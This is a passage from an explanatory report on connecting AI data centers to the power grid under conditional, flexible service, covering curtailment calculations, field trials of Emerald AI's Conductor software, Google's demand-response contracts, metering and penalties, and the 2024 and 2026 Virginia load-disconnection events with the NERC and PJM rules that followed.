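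This would eliminate almost all of the curtailment. A line that is out of service for 20 hours a year, at random times, would coincide with the 150 hours of high demand for only about 20 minutes a year on average. Failures aren't really random, since storms and heat cause many of them, so the true figure would be higher. But the operator has only minutes to find out whether the data center will respond. With preventive cuts, the site gives up more energy, but the operator can check the meter while the grid is still safe.

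A regional power shortage can happen even when the local wires have plenty of room, so the contract needs a commitment for it that is separate from the one tied to the 700 MW threshold. Brancucci and colleagues want regulators to treat the two commitments as independent unless the parties deliberately combine them. The two kinds of cut add up to 39 to 67 hours a year at their four constrained sites. The real total could be lower because some of those hours may overlap, and the researchers didn't calculate how many.

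Many existing contracts and laws let an operator disconnect large customers in an emergency, but this right doesn't remove the need for a grid upgrade. Walsh and colleagues explain that planners still design the grid so that such emergencies almost never happen. But a customer with a flexibility commitment expects to cut its power use as part of normal operation, often well before the operator would declare an emergency.

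### Temporary and permanent arrangements

After the parties sign, the utility builds the site's own link to the grid, tests the controls and switches on the connection. Brancucci and colleagues assume that these steps take about two years, as long as building the data center, while major transmission upgrades take five to seven years. The site would therefore run under conditional service for three to five years.

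In a temporary arrangement, the utility keeps building in the meantime. When new equipment raises the local limit from 1,000 to 1,200 MW, the formula gives zero in every hour, and the local limit no longer prevents firm service for all 300 MW. California's standard offer is a temporary arrangement, and accepting it doesn't change a customer's place in line for full service. Utility Dive reported that conditional service in SPP can last up to seven years while the customer acquires firm service.

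Under a permanent arrangement, the utility never builds the extra 200 MW of capacity for this customer, and the data center remains flexible for as long as it takes service. The first study is much the same whether the commitment is temporary or permanent. In forecasts for later years, however, planners must still count the full 300 MW if the commitment is temporary, while they can count 100 MW at the peak if it is permanent.

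For this reason Walsh and colleagues would reserve the larger rewards for permanent commitments. They recommend that utilities study permanently flexible customers ahead of others and charge them lower rates for the wires, to reflect the equipment they make unnecessary. A temporarily flexible customer would still connect early, but would not move ahead in the queue or pay lower rates. This would determine the order of the queue, which the alliance's principles don't specify.

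In February 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, outlined a permanent option for load that would "never" draw power from the grid, and a temporary one for customers whose draw ERCOT could control. Walsh and colleagues argue that this definition of "permanent" is stricter than necessary, because a data center can use the grid for most of the year and still avoid an upgrade by cutting its draw in the right hours.

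Developers may have reasons to prefer either a temporary or a permanent commitment. A temporary commitment has an end date, which lenders and tenants will like, but the developer may buy 125 MW of batteries or generators that it needs for only a few summers. A permanent commitment makes better use of that equipment, but it binds the site for decades. Its computers, tenants and workloads will change in that time, and a future tenant may have much less work that can wait.

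### Several flexible sites behind one bottleneck

A study of one flexible site can become outdated when another applies to connect nearby. If a second data center applies for 100 MW in the same area, all of its load has to be flexible because the first site has taken the remaining firm capacity. The two sites together need 400 MW, so one or both must now cut power use whenever existing load passes 600 MW.

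Adding another 100 MW of data center load increases the required cut by 100 MW in each of the original 150 hours. If existing load is between 600 and 700 MW in a further 300 hours, those hours now require cuts too. If those cuts average about 42 MW, total curtailment more than triples, from 12,000 to 39,500 MWh.

The burden on each site depends on how cuts are divided. If the last customer to connect is the first to be cut, the older data center still loses 0.46% of its energy, and the newer one loses 3.1%. If the two share cuts in proportion to their flexible megawatts, the newer site's loss falls to 1.5%, but the older site's more than doubles, to 1.0%. A developer whose contract doesn't specify how cuts will be divided can't know how much energy its site could lose.

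Brancucci and colleagues saw a similar effect when they connected all six of their PJM sites at once. Curtailment ranged from 4 to 166 hours a year, compared with 0 to 35 hours when they studied the sites separately. They also raised each site from 500 to 700 MW in the combined run, so it isn't clear how much of the increase came from the sites competing for the same lines. The researchers leave open whether later customers should be cut first, all customers should share the cuts equally, or an auction should decide.

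### Growing demand and late upgrades

Existing customers can also use up the spare capacity. If homes and businesses in the example add 50 MW to demand in every hour, the overshoot grows by 50 MW in each of the original 150 hours, and perhaps 100 more hours go over the limit by an average of 25 MW. The data center's annual cut rises from 12,000 to 22,000 MWh, or 0.84%. Its owner may still accept that, but at the new peak of 950 MW the grid needs a cut of 250 MW, and the contract provides only 200 MW.

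The utility would then have to break its promise of firm service to the data center or disconnect someone else. The mistake was promising all 100 MW of spare capacity as firm service while demand was growing. A more cautious planner might have offered 50 MW firm and 250 MW flexible. That would have left room for the growth, but the developer would have had to pay for more backup.

Johnson and colleagues found that curtailment also rises quickly at the national scale. When they added 50 GW of new load without building power plants, that load had to be cut in 16 hours a year on average. The average rose to 62 hours at 75 GW and 146 hours at 100 GW. Their model placed the new load where the grid could best handle it, so less careful siting would raise these numbers.

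When a conditional connection is temporary, the completion date of the upgrades is very important. A site that expected four summers of cuts may face seven if a transformer arrives late or a court blocks a line, and demand around it will probably have grown in the meantime. If SPP's seven-year period ends before firm service is available, the customer will need an extension or will have to draw less power. A well-drafted contract would specify which applies and whether the utility owes anything for the delay.

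Some upgrades may never be built. A developer whose 300 MW data center already gets more than 99% of the energy it wants has little reason to press for a new line, especially if it would have to pay for it, and a utility with other customers still waiting may send its crews elsewhere. The temporary arrangement then becomes permanent without anyone having planned it. In the example, existing customers and the data center's firm service already use all of the grid's capacity at the peak, so the next factory or housing development to apply would have to wait for the upgrade.

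## How a data center cuts its power draw, and what the tests showed

In the earlier example, the utility needs the 300 MW data center to draw only 100 MW from the grid at the peak. The operator can reduce the computers' power use by slowing, pausing or relocating their work, or keep them running on its own batteries and generators. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, a University of Alberta review by Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026), recommends matching each grid problem to a resource that responds on a similar timescale. No single resource covers everything from a voltage dip to a three-day cold snap. The table draws on the review's figures and on the field trials.

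| Means | Response time | How long it lasts | Cost to the computing user | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing, pausing or shrinking jobs | Seconds to about a minute | Hours | Work finishes later | Spare live services if they fill the site |
| Moving work to another site | Usually minutes or more | As long as the other site has room | Slightly slower answers | Help if both grids are short |
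| Batteries | Milliseconds to seconds | Minutes to about four hours | None while they are charged | Cover a long shortage |
| On-site gas generators | Minutes | As long as fuel and permits allow | None if the switch goes smoothly | Respond instantly |

### Slowing, pausing and shrinking jobs

AI computing runs mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. An operator can cap the power each GPU may draw, which makes the chip run at a lower voltage and clock speed. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of such caps on Nvidia's A100 chips. Caps close to the chip's 400-watt rating slowed computing only slightly, while lower caps slowed it much more. A cap also takes effect almost at once.

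For a bigger cut, the operator can pause a job. The software first saves a checkpoint, a copy of the work so far, so the job can resume later without starting again. The operator can instead move the job onto fewer GPUs, which also requires a checkpoint but lets the work continue more slowly.

Paused computers still use power. Mughees and colleagues put the idle level of an AI facility at 20 to 25% of its full draw, so the 300 MW data center would still draw about 60 to 75 MW if it paused every job. That meets the 100 MW limit, but all computing at the site would stop. Pausing jobs would not be enough in the many regions where Johnson and colleagues' model required cuts of more than 90% in at least one hour. There the operator would have to switch servers off or run them on batteries or generators.

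How much a site can cut this way depends on the work it is doing. Batch work, such as running a model over a million documents overnight, is the easiest to postpone because nobody is waiting for each answer. Fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts an existing model with further training, can often wait too.

Training a large model is harder to classify. Colangelo and colleagues treat training as flexible because jobs can stop at a checkpoint and resume later. Mughees and colleagues write that, from hour to hour, a training run resembles a large and fairly firm industrial load, because it keeps thousands of GPUs near full power for days or months. Meta used 16,000 GPUs to train one version of its Llama 3 model. The owner of such a run can stop it but has strong reasons not to. The GPUs also constantly exchange results and wait for one another, so slowing some of them slows the whole run.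 If a campus is devoted to a single run, it has no lower-priority job to pause instead.

Live inference, in which a model answers users as they ask, is the least flexible workload. Mughees and colleagues call it effectively impossible to schedule around the grid, because users are promised quick answers. Use also varies through the day, so it may be high when demand on the grid is high. To cut power, the operator can accept slower answers or send requests elsewhere.

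### Sending requests to another city

*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether inference could move between two Oracle data centers, in Ashburn, Virginia, and Chicago. Each had a 60 kW cluster of 80 Nvidia GPUs running the same language model. A software load balancer sent requests to one cluster or the other, depending on how quickly each was responding.

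During a winter peak on Dominion's system, the researchers capped the Ashburn GPUs at 375 watts each and took some out of use. They lowered the power over 15 minutes and held it there for three hours. About 10% of the traffic moved to Chicago, where power use rose by 3.1 kW. In Ashburn, the average wait for the first piece of an answer grew by about 30 milliseconds, which a person would hardly notice. The wait in Chicago rose briefly until more GPUs came into use there.

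The requests came from a benchmarking tool, not from customers, although the paper describes them as live traffic. The test also moved little power, about 5% of one cluster's rating. Moving 75 MW of inference would require a similar amount of idle computing and spare grid capacity at the receiving site, and somebody would have to pay for the idle GPUs. A training run would be harder to move, because its data and checkpoints would have to move too.

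Moving computing from Ashburn to Chicago could relieve an overloaded line in Virginia. It would do little to help if PJM as a whole ran short of power plants, because both cities are in PJM and the computing would use about as much of the region's supply in either one.

### Running on batteries and generators

Data centers commonly have an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a set of batteries that takes over within milliseconds when grid power fails and powers the computers until the generators start. Some UPS systems can also support the grid. Microsoft has used UPS batteries this way at a data center in Ireland since 2022, according to Mughees and colleagues. But a UPS typically stores only enough energy to run the computers for minutes, and using it to help the grid leaves less to protect them.

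Longer cuts need a larger battery. Computing users notice nothing while it discharges, so it suits live inference, but it eventually runs out. EPRI's *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), a joint report with Emerald AI, National Grid and the cloud company Nebius, gives a typical duration of two to four hours. Covering the example's 200 MW cut for four hours would take 800 MWh of usable storage. The longest shortfall in Brancucci and colleagues' study lasted 16 hours, and covering the full cut for that long would take 3,200 MWh. The battery must then recharge before the next event, perhaps from a grid that is still short of power.

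Verrus, a member of the alliance, designs data centers around large batteries. It demonstrated its technology at a federal laboratory in Colorado, according to *Data Centers as Grid Stabilizers*, a blog post by the data center contractor Introl. According to the post, the system can respond in 10 seconds, stop drawing grid power within a minute and run on batteries for about four hours. These are Verrus's own specifications, and an independent test of a full-size site would be much stronger evidence.

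Generators can run longer than batteries but start more slowly. Gas engines and simple gas turbines can raise their output by 20 to 60 MW a minute, according to Mughees and colleagues, so once running, they would take about 3 to 10 minutes to replace 200 MW. A battery can supply power in the meantime. The generators can then run as long as the fuel supply and the site's air permit allow, but they cause local pollution.

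Operators also have to control how fast they make the switch. On 22 July 2026, a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia caused data centers there to drop more than 3 GW of demand from the grid, and voltage rose across the region. The equipment was protecting the computers as designed. To help the grid, a site must cut its demand gradually, at an agreed rate, and return to grid power gradually too.

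### How Conductor decides which jobs to slow

Emerald AI's Conductor software automates the computing side of these cuts. Colangelo and colleagues describe how it worked in the first field trial, beginning with a label for each job:

- Flex 0 jobs must not slow down at all.
- Flex 1 jobs may lose up to 10% of their average speed over a period of three to six hours.
- Flex 2 jobs may lose up to 25%.
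- Flex 3 jobs may lose up to 50%.

Because the limits apply to an average, a Flex 3 job could stop completely for three hours of a six-hour period and still comply.

Conductor then needs an estimate of what each job would lose if it got less power. In the first trial, the team measured every job beforehand and used the results to build a simulator. The simulator's predictions of the cluster's power use were typically off by about 4.5% of the average. In a later trial, Conductor had no advance measurements and built a power profile of each type of job while the jobs ran.

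When the grid is under stress, the utility sends a signal that states the size of the cut, when it starts, how long it lasts, and how quickly power must fall and later recover. Conductor searches for a set of controls that meets the target without taking any job past its limit. Colangelo and colleagues tried two strategies. The "greedy" strategy took as much as possible from the most flexible jobs first, to affect fewer jobs. The "fair" strategy spread the slowdown across jobs in proportion to their limits. Power caps with the fair strategy gave the best average speed, because Conductor can adjust caps in small steps. Pausing jobs with the greedy strategy affected the fewest jobs.

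Conductor sends the chosen power caps to the servers. If it has to pause a job, it first signals the job to save a checkpoint. It measures power throughout the event and adjusts the controls as needed. At the end, it restores power gradually so that the site's power draw doesn't jump above its earlier level.

How much the flexible servers must cut their power depends heavily on the mix of jobs. In one mix from the first trial, 6 of the 32 servers ran Flex 0 inference. If all the servers drew the same power, the other 26 would have to cut theirs by 31% for the total to fall by 25%. In another mix, 14 servers were off limits, so the remaining 18 would have to cut theirs by 44%. If more than three-quarters of the servers ran live inference, Conductor could not cut the site's power by 25% even by switching off all the others.

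### The Phoenix trial

The first trial took place in May 2025 at an Oracle data center in Phoenix, Arizona. It used 32 servers with a total of 256 GPUs, which could draw about 102 kW at 400 watts each. The local utilities set a target of a 25% cut for three hours during peak demand, with 15 minutes to ramp down and 15 to ramp back up.

Conductor met the target twice. On 1 May, during Arizona Public Service's peak demand, it paused jobs and moved them onto fewer GPUs. On 3 May, during Salt River Project's peak, it combined pauses with power caps. The team also replayed a California emergency from August 2020, in which the grid operator needed a 15% cut and then a further 10%. In all, it ran 33 experiments, each lasting three to six hours, with 212 jobs. Every experiment met its power target, and no job slowed by more than its label allowed.

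Many of the labels allowed a 25 or 50% loss of speed, so that last result doesn't mean the jobs ran at normal speed. The researchers had chosen the jobs and assigned the labels in consultation with industry partners. A customer who pays for a GPU by the hour might choose a stricter label unless the looser one came with a discount. Flex 0 jobs, including live inference, ran unchanged, so the trial shows how a cluster can cut power by adjusting its other jobs.

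The researchers measured power at the GPUs, whereas a utility would measure it at the meter for the whole site. The percentage cut can be smaller at the meter because cooling and electrical losses may not fall by the same proportion as computing. For example, if a site uses 100 MW for computing and 20 MW for everything else, a 25% cut in computing alone lowers the meter reading from 120 to 95 MW, or 21%. *GridPilot* (2026), an academic project, puts this shortfall at 2.5 to 5.8 percentage points and proposes a correction. A site could make up the difference by cutting computing further, but only if its contract and its software both use the meter reading.

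### The London trial

The second major trial, in December 2025, gave the grid companies more control. Over five days, National Grid and EPRI ran 22 events on a 130 kW cluster of 96 newer Nvidia GPUs at a new Nebius data center in London. The two organizations chose the size, timing and ramp of each cut through an online portal, and Emerald AI did not know these details in advance. Jobs started and finished at random, several times an hour in most experiments. According to the trial report, the 22 events contained more than 200 separate power targets, and Conductor met all of them. National Grid instead describes more than 200 "grid events."

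Some of the test events were based on real ones. In one, the cluster reduced its power at the moment when millions of households would have been switching on kettles after a football match. Another recreated a lightning strike in August 2019, after which Britain lost 1.38 GW of generation within seconds. The cluster received no warning and cut its power by 30% within 40 seconds. In a separate test, it cut its power by 40% in about a minute.

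On another occasion, the grid companies sent four surprise events within 10 hours. EPRI reports that the cluster completed the two immediate cuts in under 30 and 70 seconds and held the longer ones for their full duration. Williams and colleagues give slightly different times, under 40 seconds and one minute. Either is fast enough to relieve many overloaded lines. Industrial batteries can respond in less than a second, so the trial report's comparison of the cluster to them is too generous. After a loss like the one in 2019, frequency starts to fall long before 40 seconds.

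The longer tests involved power cuts of 10 to 40% for between two and ten hours. In the ten-hour test, which cut power by only 10%, the highest-priority jobs kept 98.8% of their normal speed. Lower-priority jobs could absorb a cut of that size fairly easily, so the result doesn't show how much a ten-hour cut of 40% would slow the highest-priority jobs.

This trial was more realistic than the one in Phoenix because the cuts came without warning, the software had no job schedule, and the team checked its estimates against power meters on the racks. But EPRI notes that Nebius had taken the cluster out of production for the tests. No customers were waiting on the jobs, which were fine-tuning and other training work and, according to Williams and colleagues, some batch inference.

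### Who has checked the results

Emerald AI took part in all three trials, and its employees wrote most of the papers about them. Because the company sells the software, independent confirmation would be valuable, and the utilities' involvement provides some. They set the targets in Phoenix, and in London they decided when to send targets without consulting Emerald AI. *Nature Energy* also published a peer-reviewed version of the Phoenix results in 2026. But the partners had their own reasons to want the trials to succeed, and nobody outside the group appears to have repeated the tests on a comparable cluster.

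*GridPilot* is the closest to an independent measurement from 2026. Its software adjusted GPU power in under a second, well within the strictest European requirement its developers found. They tested it on three older Nvidia GPUs, which is enough to measure how fast the chips respond but provides little evidence about how a full data center would.

EPRI organized the London trial and helped run the other two through DCFlex, a research program it started in October 2024 to demonstrate flexible data centers. More than 65 organizations have joined, including Google, Meta, Nvidia, utilities and grid operators. The program also works on utility incentives, planning methods and building designs. In February 2026 it announced six more demonstration projects in the United States and Europe. These projects could provide the missing evidence, particularly if they include live customer work and publish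 readings from the site meter.

### From 130 kilowatts to a campus

The 300 MW data center in the example is about 2,300 times the size of the London cluster. Managing power should be easier in some ways at that scale, because the starts and stops of thousands of separate jobs average out and the software has more jobs it can slow. That advantage disappears if one training run uses the whole campus. Cooling is harder to manage in a larger data center, because the operator has to coordinate airflow, pumps and power across many rooms as the computers' heat output changes.

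The partners planned to test this at Aurora, a 96 MW data center that Digital Realty is building in Manassas, Virginia. Axios' *Nvidia backs new data center to reduce electricity spikes* (2025) describes Aurora as the first commercial use of software that adjusts a site's power draw in real time. Aurora would be more than 700 times the size of the London cluster, and a 25% cut there would free 24 MW, enough to noticeably reduce the load on a local substation.

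Aurora is behind its original schedule. When Nvidia, Emerald AI, Digital Realty, PJM and EPRI announced it in October 2025, they planned to open it in the first half of 2026 (S&P Global, 2025). EPRI later said the flexibility test would take place in late 2026, and Mughees and colleagues listed the same period for commissioning in their August status table. By early December the partners had apparently announced neither an opening nor any test results, so the largest published trials of Conductor are still at roughly a tenth of a megawatt.

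### Google's gigawatt of demand response

In March, Google announced in *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth* (Terrell, 2026) that it had put 1 GW of demand response into long-term contracts with five utilities: Indiana Michigan Power, the Tennessee Valley Authority, Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE Energy. Michael Terrell, who heads Google's advanced energy work, writes that the company can limit or shift part of the machine-learning work at the sites covered by these contracts during certain hours or times of year.

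The method grew out of software that Google built in 2020 to run energy-intensive tasks where and when renewable power was plentiful. *How Google turned its climate program into an AI booster* (Wittenberg, 2026) reports that the company now uses the same ability to move tasks between data centers as a way to get grid connections sooner. Google has its own chips and software and a lot of work that can wait, which a company renting space to many tenants may lack.

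Google would not tell Wittenberg the exact terms of its contracts, and Terrell said each agreement was different, so the public doesn't know how many hours a year a utility can ask for a cut, how much notice it must give, or what Google pays if it fails to make one. Kearney, reporting for Reuters, writes that the contracts make "up to" 1 GW of cuts available at peak demand. The sites are spread from Tennessee to Minnesota, so no single grid operator can call on the full gigawatt.

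The Indiana contract, which covers Google's data center in Fort Wayne, is partly public because it needed state approval. T&D World's *I&M and Google Submit Joint Contract Proposal Focused on Demand Response* (2025) describes a commitment to reduce or shift electricity use when demand is high. Testimony summarized by the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission (2026) describes a second part, in which Google transfers "accredited capacity" to the utility, meaning generating capacity that PJM's rules allow the utility to count toward its supply requirement. The utility therefore benefits from power plant capacity as well as from changes in the data center's electricity use.

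Google has cut power use in at least one real emergency. During Winter Storm Fern in early 2026, it reduced demand at an Oklahoma data center at the request of the Grand River Dam Authority, a public utility that is not among the five. This is better evidence of willingness than any trial, because Google was running its own business at the time. Wittenberg doesn't report the size or length of the cut, so this example can't confirm the gigawatt figure. Mughees and colleagues conclude that flexibility on this scale is still more often under contract or being commissioned than tested in operation.

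Terrell acknowledges that each data center can adjust its power use only so far and that Google can offer this flexibility only in some locations. Google is also buying flexibility from other customers' equipment through a deal with Voltus in PJM. The deal began at 100 MW and had grown to more than 1 GW by October, as Howland (2026) reported in *Google supersizes PJM virtual power plant to more than 1 GW*. That gigawatt is separate from the one in the utility contracts. A Google executive explained that buying flexibility from other customers is often quicker and cheaper than making Google's own data centers flexible, Lutz (2026) reports in *Google to fund 100-MW virtual power plant in PJM*.

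## How flexibility is measured and enforced

The trials show that data centers can cut their power use when their operators want to. But a planner who skips a grid upgrade depends on cuts that may be needed years later, under a different owner, on a day when computing is especially profitable. In the earlier example, the 300 MW data center has to drop to 100 MW at the peak. If it drops only to 150 MW, the grid is 50 MW over its limit, and the utility should have built the upgrade.

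No data center can guarantee that it will cut its power use every time, but planners don't expect perfect reliability from power plants either. They know roughly how often plants break down and hold reserves to cover the failures. They have no such record for flexible data centers, and they also need to know whether several sites might fail to cut power at the same time. Unrelated faults would rarely affect ten sites in the same hour, but one bad update could if they all run the same control software.

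The alliance accepts that flexibility must be "verifiable and enforceable." Sharma Frank, writing for CSIS, proposes a "telemetry-based handshake" between the customer and the grid, whichever equipment is used to reduce demand. Telemetry is the live transmission of measurements to a control room.

### Meters, live data and tests

The meter should be at the connection point, where it measures the site's net draw from the grid, including battery charging and minus on-site generation. The readings have to be frequent. If a data center with a 100 MW limit drew 200 MW for half an hour and nothing for the next half hour, an hourly meter would record an average of 100 MW and show that it had complied, even though it could have overloaded the grid for 30 minutes.

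Control room operators also need information about what the site can do next, such as how much charge its batteries hold. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) describes draft standards from August that would require grid operators to list the data they need and data center owners to supply it.

Before releasing the full connection, the utility can test the site by ordering it to cut its draw from 300 to 100 MW and stay there for the longest period in the contract. A harder test would start with the batteries half empty. But a new data center rarely has all its servers on the first day, and a site drawing 80 MW can't demonstrate a 200 MW cut. The utility could instead release capacity in steps and repeat the test at each one.

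Computer models are used to test faults that nobody would deliberately create on a working grid. ERCOT requires detailed models to verify that computing loads can stay connected through disturbances, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026). A model's accuracy depends on how closely it matches the installed equipment, so NERC's drafts would require owners to document that match and update their data at least every 13 months.

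The contract also has to specify what the site does if the communication link fails. The safest rule for the grid is for the site to drop to its firm 100 MW within a few minutes and stay there until the link returns, but on a mild night that would stop a lot of computing for no benefit. The site could instead follow a schedule sent the day before, which works for forecast peaks but not for a power line that has just failed. NERC's drafts would require grid operators and data center operators to detect a loss of person-to-person communication. As Meier summarizes them, the drafts don't specify how much power the site may draw while communication is lost.

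### A cut below a baseline, or a cap

Demand response programs often measure a customer's cut in power use against a baseline, an estimate of what the customer would have used if the program hadn't requested a cut. This estimate commonly comes from the customer's use on recent similar days, so the customer can influence it.

Suppose the data center needs only 180 MW for its regular work this month. On the days that count toward the baseline, it also runs low-value jobs that could have waited, which raises its draw to 300 MW. When the utility asks for a cut, the operator leaves those jobs off, draws 180 MW, and gets credit for a 120 MW cut. The grid gains nothing, because the site needed only 180 MW anyway. An honest operator can earn the same false credit if a large training run happens to end the day before the request.

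A cap limits the site's total draw. If the cap is 100 MW, a reading of 180 MW violates it by 80 MW, regardless of the site's past use. A cap also suits grid planning, because transformers overheat from the total power flowing through them. For data centers built beside power plants, FERC has ordered PJM to create services that reflect a customer's ability to limit its draw, according to JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load*.

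Caps leave room for other kinds of gaming. A developer that expects to use 200 MW could request 300 MW and claim credit for giving up 100 MW it never planned to use. This wouldn't endanger the transformer, but it would get the developer an unearned discount if the utility lowered connection charges in proportion to the promised cut. A company with two data centers behind the same bottleneck could also move work from one to the other. The first would meet its cap without relieving the grid, unless the second had a cap too or the contract set one limit for both.

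### Penalties and the switch

The simplest sanction is a charge for every megawatt-hour used above the cap. Whether it deters an operator depends on how much the operator earns from computing. Suppose the operator rents out GPUs for $2 an hour each, and each GPU uses 2 kW, including its share of cooling. One megawatt-hour then runs 500 GPUs for an hour and brings in $1,000. Stopping 200 MW of this work for four hours would cost the operator $800,000 in revenue. At a penalty of $500 per megawatt-hour, the operator would make more money by ignoring the order to cut power and paying $400,000.

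The same penalty could be enough for an operator with charged batteries or with jobs that can run later, because complying costs it much less. But the penalty also affects whether the developer buys batteries. The example site has to forgo 12,000 MWh a year. If it never cut its power use, it would owe $6 million a year, which a developer might treat as an ordinary expense. A much higher charge would make that less likely, although lenders may object to a large or unlimited liability.

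Losing the conditional connection would cost the operator far more. If the utility held the site to its firm 100 MW until the upgrades were finished, the operator would lose about $1.7 billion a year in rent at the same prices. The utility could also move the customer down the queue for firm service. The utility may hesitate to impose so large a loss for one missed cut, especially since it would also lose electricity sales. A threat to take away 25 MW after the first failure and more after each later one would be more credible.

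None of these sanctions relieves an overloaded line while the site is still drawing too much power, so the utility also needs a way to disconnect the site. If only the data center can reduce its load, the utility has to send a limit and wait for the site to comply. A circuit breaker at the substation, controlled by the utility, lets it cut the site off directly, and the planner no longer has to rely on the incentives of the data center's operator.

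A single breaker would disconnect all 300 MW, including the 100 MW of firm service. The developer can avoid this by putting the flexible 200 MW on separate circuits. The operator could then have the first few minutes to choose which jobs to slow, and the utility would open the breakers only if the power reading stayed too high. Operators have reason to fear a mistaken disconnection, but this arrangement leaves them in control as long as they cut their power use as promised.

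Some of this flexibility may become compulsory anyway. Texas already requires certain new large customers to accept cuts in grid emergencies, and NERC's drafts would require data centers to follow operating instructions. But someone at the site still has to carry out those instructions, so a planner has reason to give more credit to a breaker that the utility has tested.

### When data centers disconnect themselves

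Data centers also disconnect from the grid without being asked. On 10 July 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. Automatic switches reconnected the line several times, causing another brief fault each time. NERC's *Incident Review* lists six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. About 1,500 MW of data center load disconnected from the grid.

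The data centers' own controls moved that load to backup power, and utility equipment disconnected none of it. Controls at many sites count voltage dips. A typical setting switches the site to backup after three dips in a minute and keeps it there until staff reconnect it by hand. About 1,260 MW dropped off the grid at the third dip and stayed off for hours. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, traced the loss to about 60 separate loads at 25 to 30 substations, the largest of them 85 MW. No single site was big enough to cause much trouble, but the sites responded to the same dips in the same way.

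Grid operators have long planned for the sudden loss of a large power plant, but not for a similar loss of demand. When demand disappears, power plants briefly produce too much, so the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz. Voltage rises too, because less power flows through the lines. In a 2024 incident, the frequency reached only 60.047 hertz, and operators brought the voltage back to normal by switching off equipment that supports it.

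The July 2026 disconnection, in the same area, was more than twice as large. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that a wire pulled loose from its fitting and the protection system correctly isolated the line. About 2,970 MW of data center load switched to backup power, which raised the voltage, and about 1,100 MW more then disconnected. Demand across PJM fell by nearly 3,800 MW within about a minute. PJM counts around 10 GW of large computing load in its region, so more than a third of it disconnected after one ordinary fault.

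The second group is the best evidence that such losses can be dangerous, because the first disconnections helped cause the later ones. With more data centers in the area, or a weaker grid, the process could damage equipment or force power plants offline. That did not happen in 2026. PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, and PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* reported no significant effects on reliability. By November, when PJM was asking FERC for new rules, the same outlet described these events as serious threats.

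Flexibility doesn't solve this problem and could make it worse, because a site with large batteries and fast switches can disconnect from the grid more easily than one without them.

### The NERC standards and PJM's rules

Six days before the 2026 event, FERC ordered NERC to file a first set of standards by 31 December 2026, along with rules for registering the companies they cover (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). NERC must also file a work plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. Standards become mandatory once FERC approves them, and either NERC or FERC can enforce them.

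NERC's first set of draft standards has three parts, covering connection studies and models, operating data and instructions, and a requirement for recorders that show what happened during a disturbance. The standards would apply to computing sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more. *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* (Patel, 2026) reported that the drafts passed their final ballot in October. NERC sent FERC a proposal in November.

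But the first set contains no minimum requirement for ride-through, the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance. NERC expects to add one in 2027. The drafters chose to start with procedures and leave out technical details that are still changing. The recorders should help engineers explain the next mass disconnection, but they won't prevent it.

On 16 November, PJM asked FERC to make ride-through a condition of connection for new computing sites of 50 MW or more, starting on 16 January 2027, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026). Existing sites would have at least a year to comply.

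PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (September 2026) would require large computing sites to stay connected for at least a quarter of a second if voltage fell below half its normal level. A site could reduce its draw during the dip but would have to return to 90% of its earlier level within two seconds after the voltage recovered. The draft would also ban controls that disconnect a site only because a certain number of dips have occurred. A site whose equipment needs such a control would have to withstand at least six dips in 90 seconds.

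These limits would have covered the 2024 event, in which all six dips were much shorter than a quarter of a second. Compliance may be difficult for some older sites. NERC's review describes backup systems that combine a flywheel with a diesel engine and that staff typically reconnect by hand, which takes longer than two seconds.

### Bringing the load back

Load should return quickly after a brief dip, because the power plants that were serving it are still running. During a cut of several hours, operators turn those plants down or use their output elsewhere, so the load should return slowly. If ten sites each added 200 MW at once, the grid would immediately need another 2,000 MW. If each site added 10 MW a minute instead, the increase would take 20 minutes, and the operator could also have the sites start one after another.

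A site's controls have to handle both cases, sometimes at the same time. If a dip occurs while the 300 MW data center is holding its draw at 100 MW, it should return to about 100 MW afterward rather than 300 MW.

Recharging batteries makes it harder for a site to return to normal operation after cutting its grid use. Suppose the site has used 800 MWh of storage and may draw no more than 300 MW in total. If its computing and cooling take 250 MW, 50 MW is left for charging, and recharging takes at least 16 hours. If they take 290 MW, recharging takes at least 80 hours, and the batteries won't be full by the next afternoon's peak. The contract may therefore have to require the site to slow its computing while it recharges.

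NERC's review of the 2024 event found that how fast load returns matters as much to operators as how fast power plants change output, and it recommended putting limits in operating agreements. A proposed Texas rule would also guard against load returning too fast after a disturbance, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Risk*. Slides from PJM (2026) show that FERC has asked PJM whether it needs similar limits, but PJM's November filing left them for later. Until PJM adopts such limits, the contract for each conditional connection there will have to set its own.

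## How much grid capacity flexible data centers could free

Even if data centers reliably cut their power use, the existing grid can support only a limited number of them. Sivaram puts the limit at 100 GW nationwide if they are "just moderately flexible" in the grid's worst hours of the year. That is more than the record peak demand on the main Texas grid. Sivaram cites no source for the figure, and Parker doesn't use it in Nvidia's launch announcement.

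### The source of the 100 GW claim

The figure almost certainly comes from Duke University. NVIDIA's *How AI Factories Can Help Relieve Grid Stress*, a 2025 post about Emerald AI, credits a Duke study with the estimate that new AI data centers could unlock 100 GW of grid capacity if they cut their power use by 25% for two hours at a time, for a total of fewer than 200 hours a year. The study that fits this description is *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), which estimates 98 GW.

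Nvidia has since published other versions of the claim. In March 2026, it wrote of "up to" 100 GW and included new power plants where needed. On a page about Emerald AI, Nvidia says the 100 GW could be harnessed "immediately" on existing grids. The March wording is closest to the study, which warns against concluding that the country can meet its growing demand without new power plants or a bigger grid.

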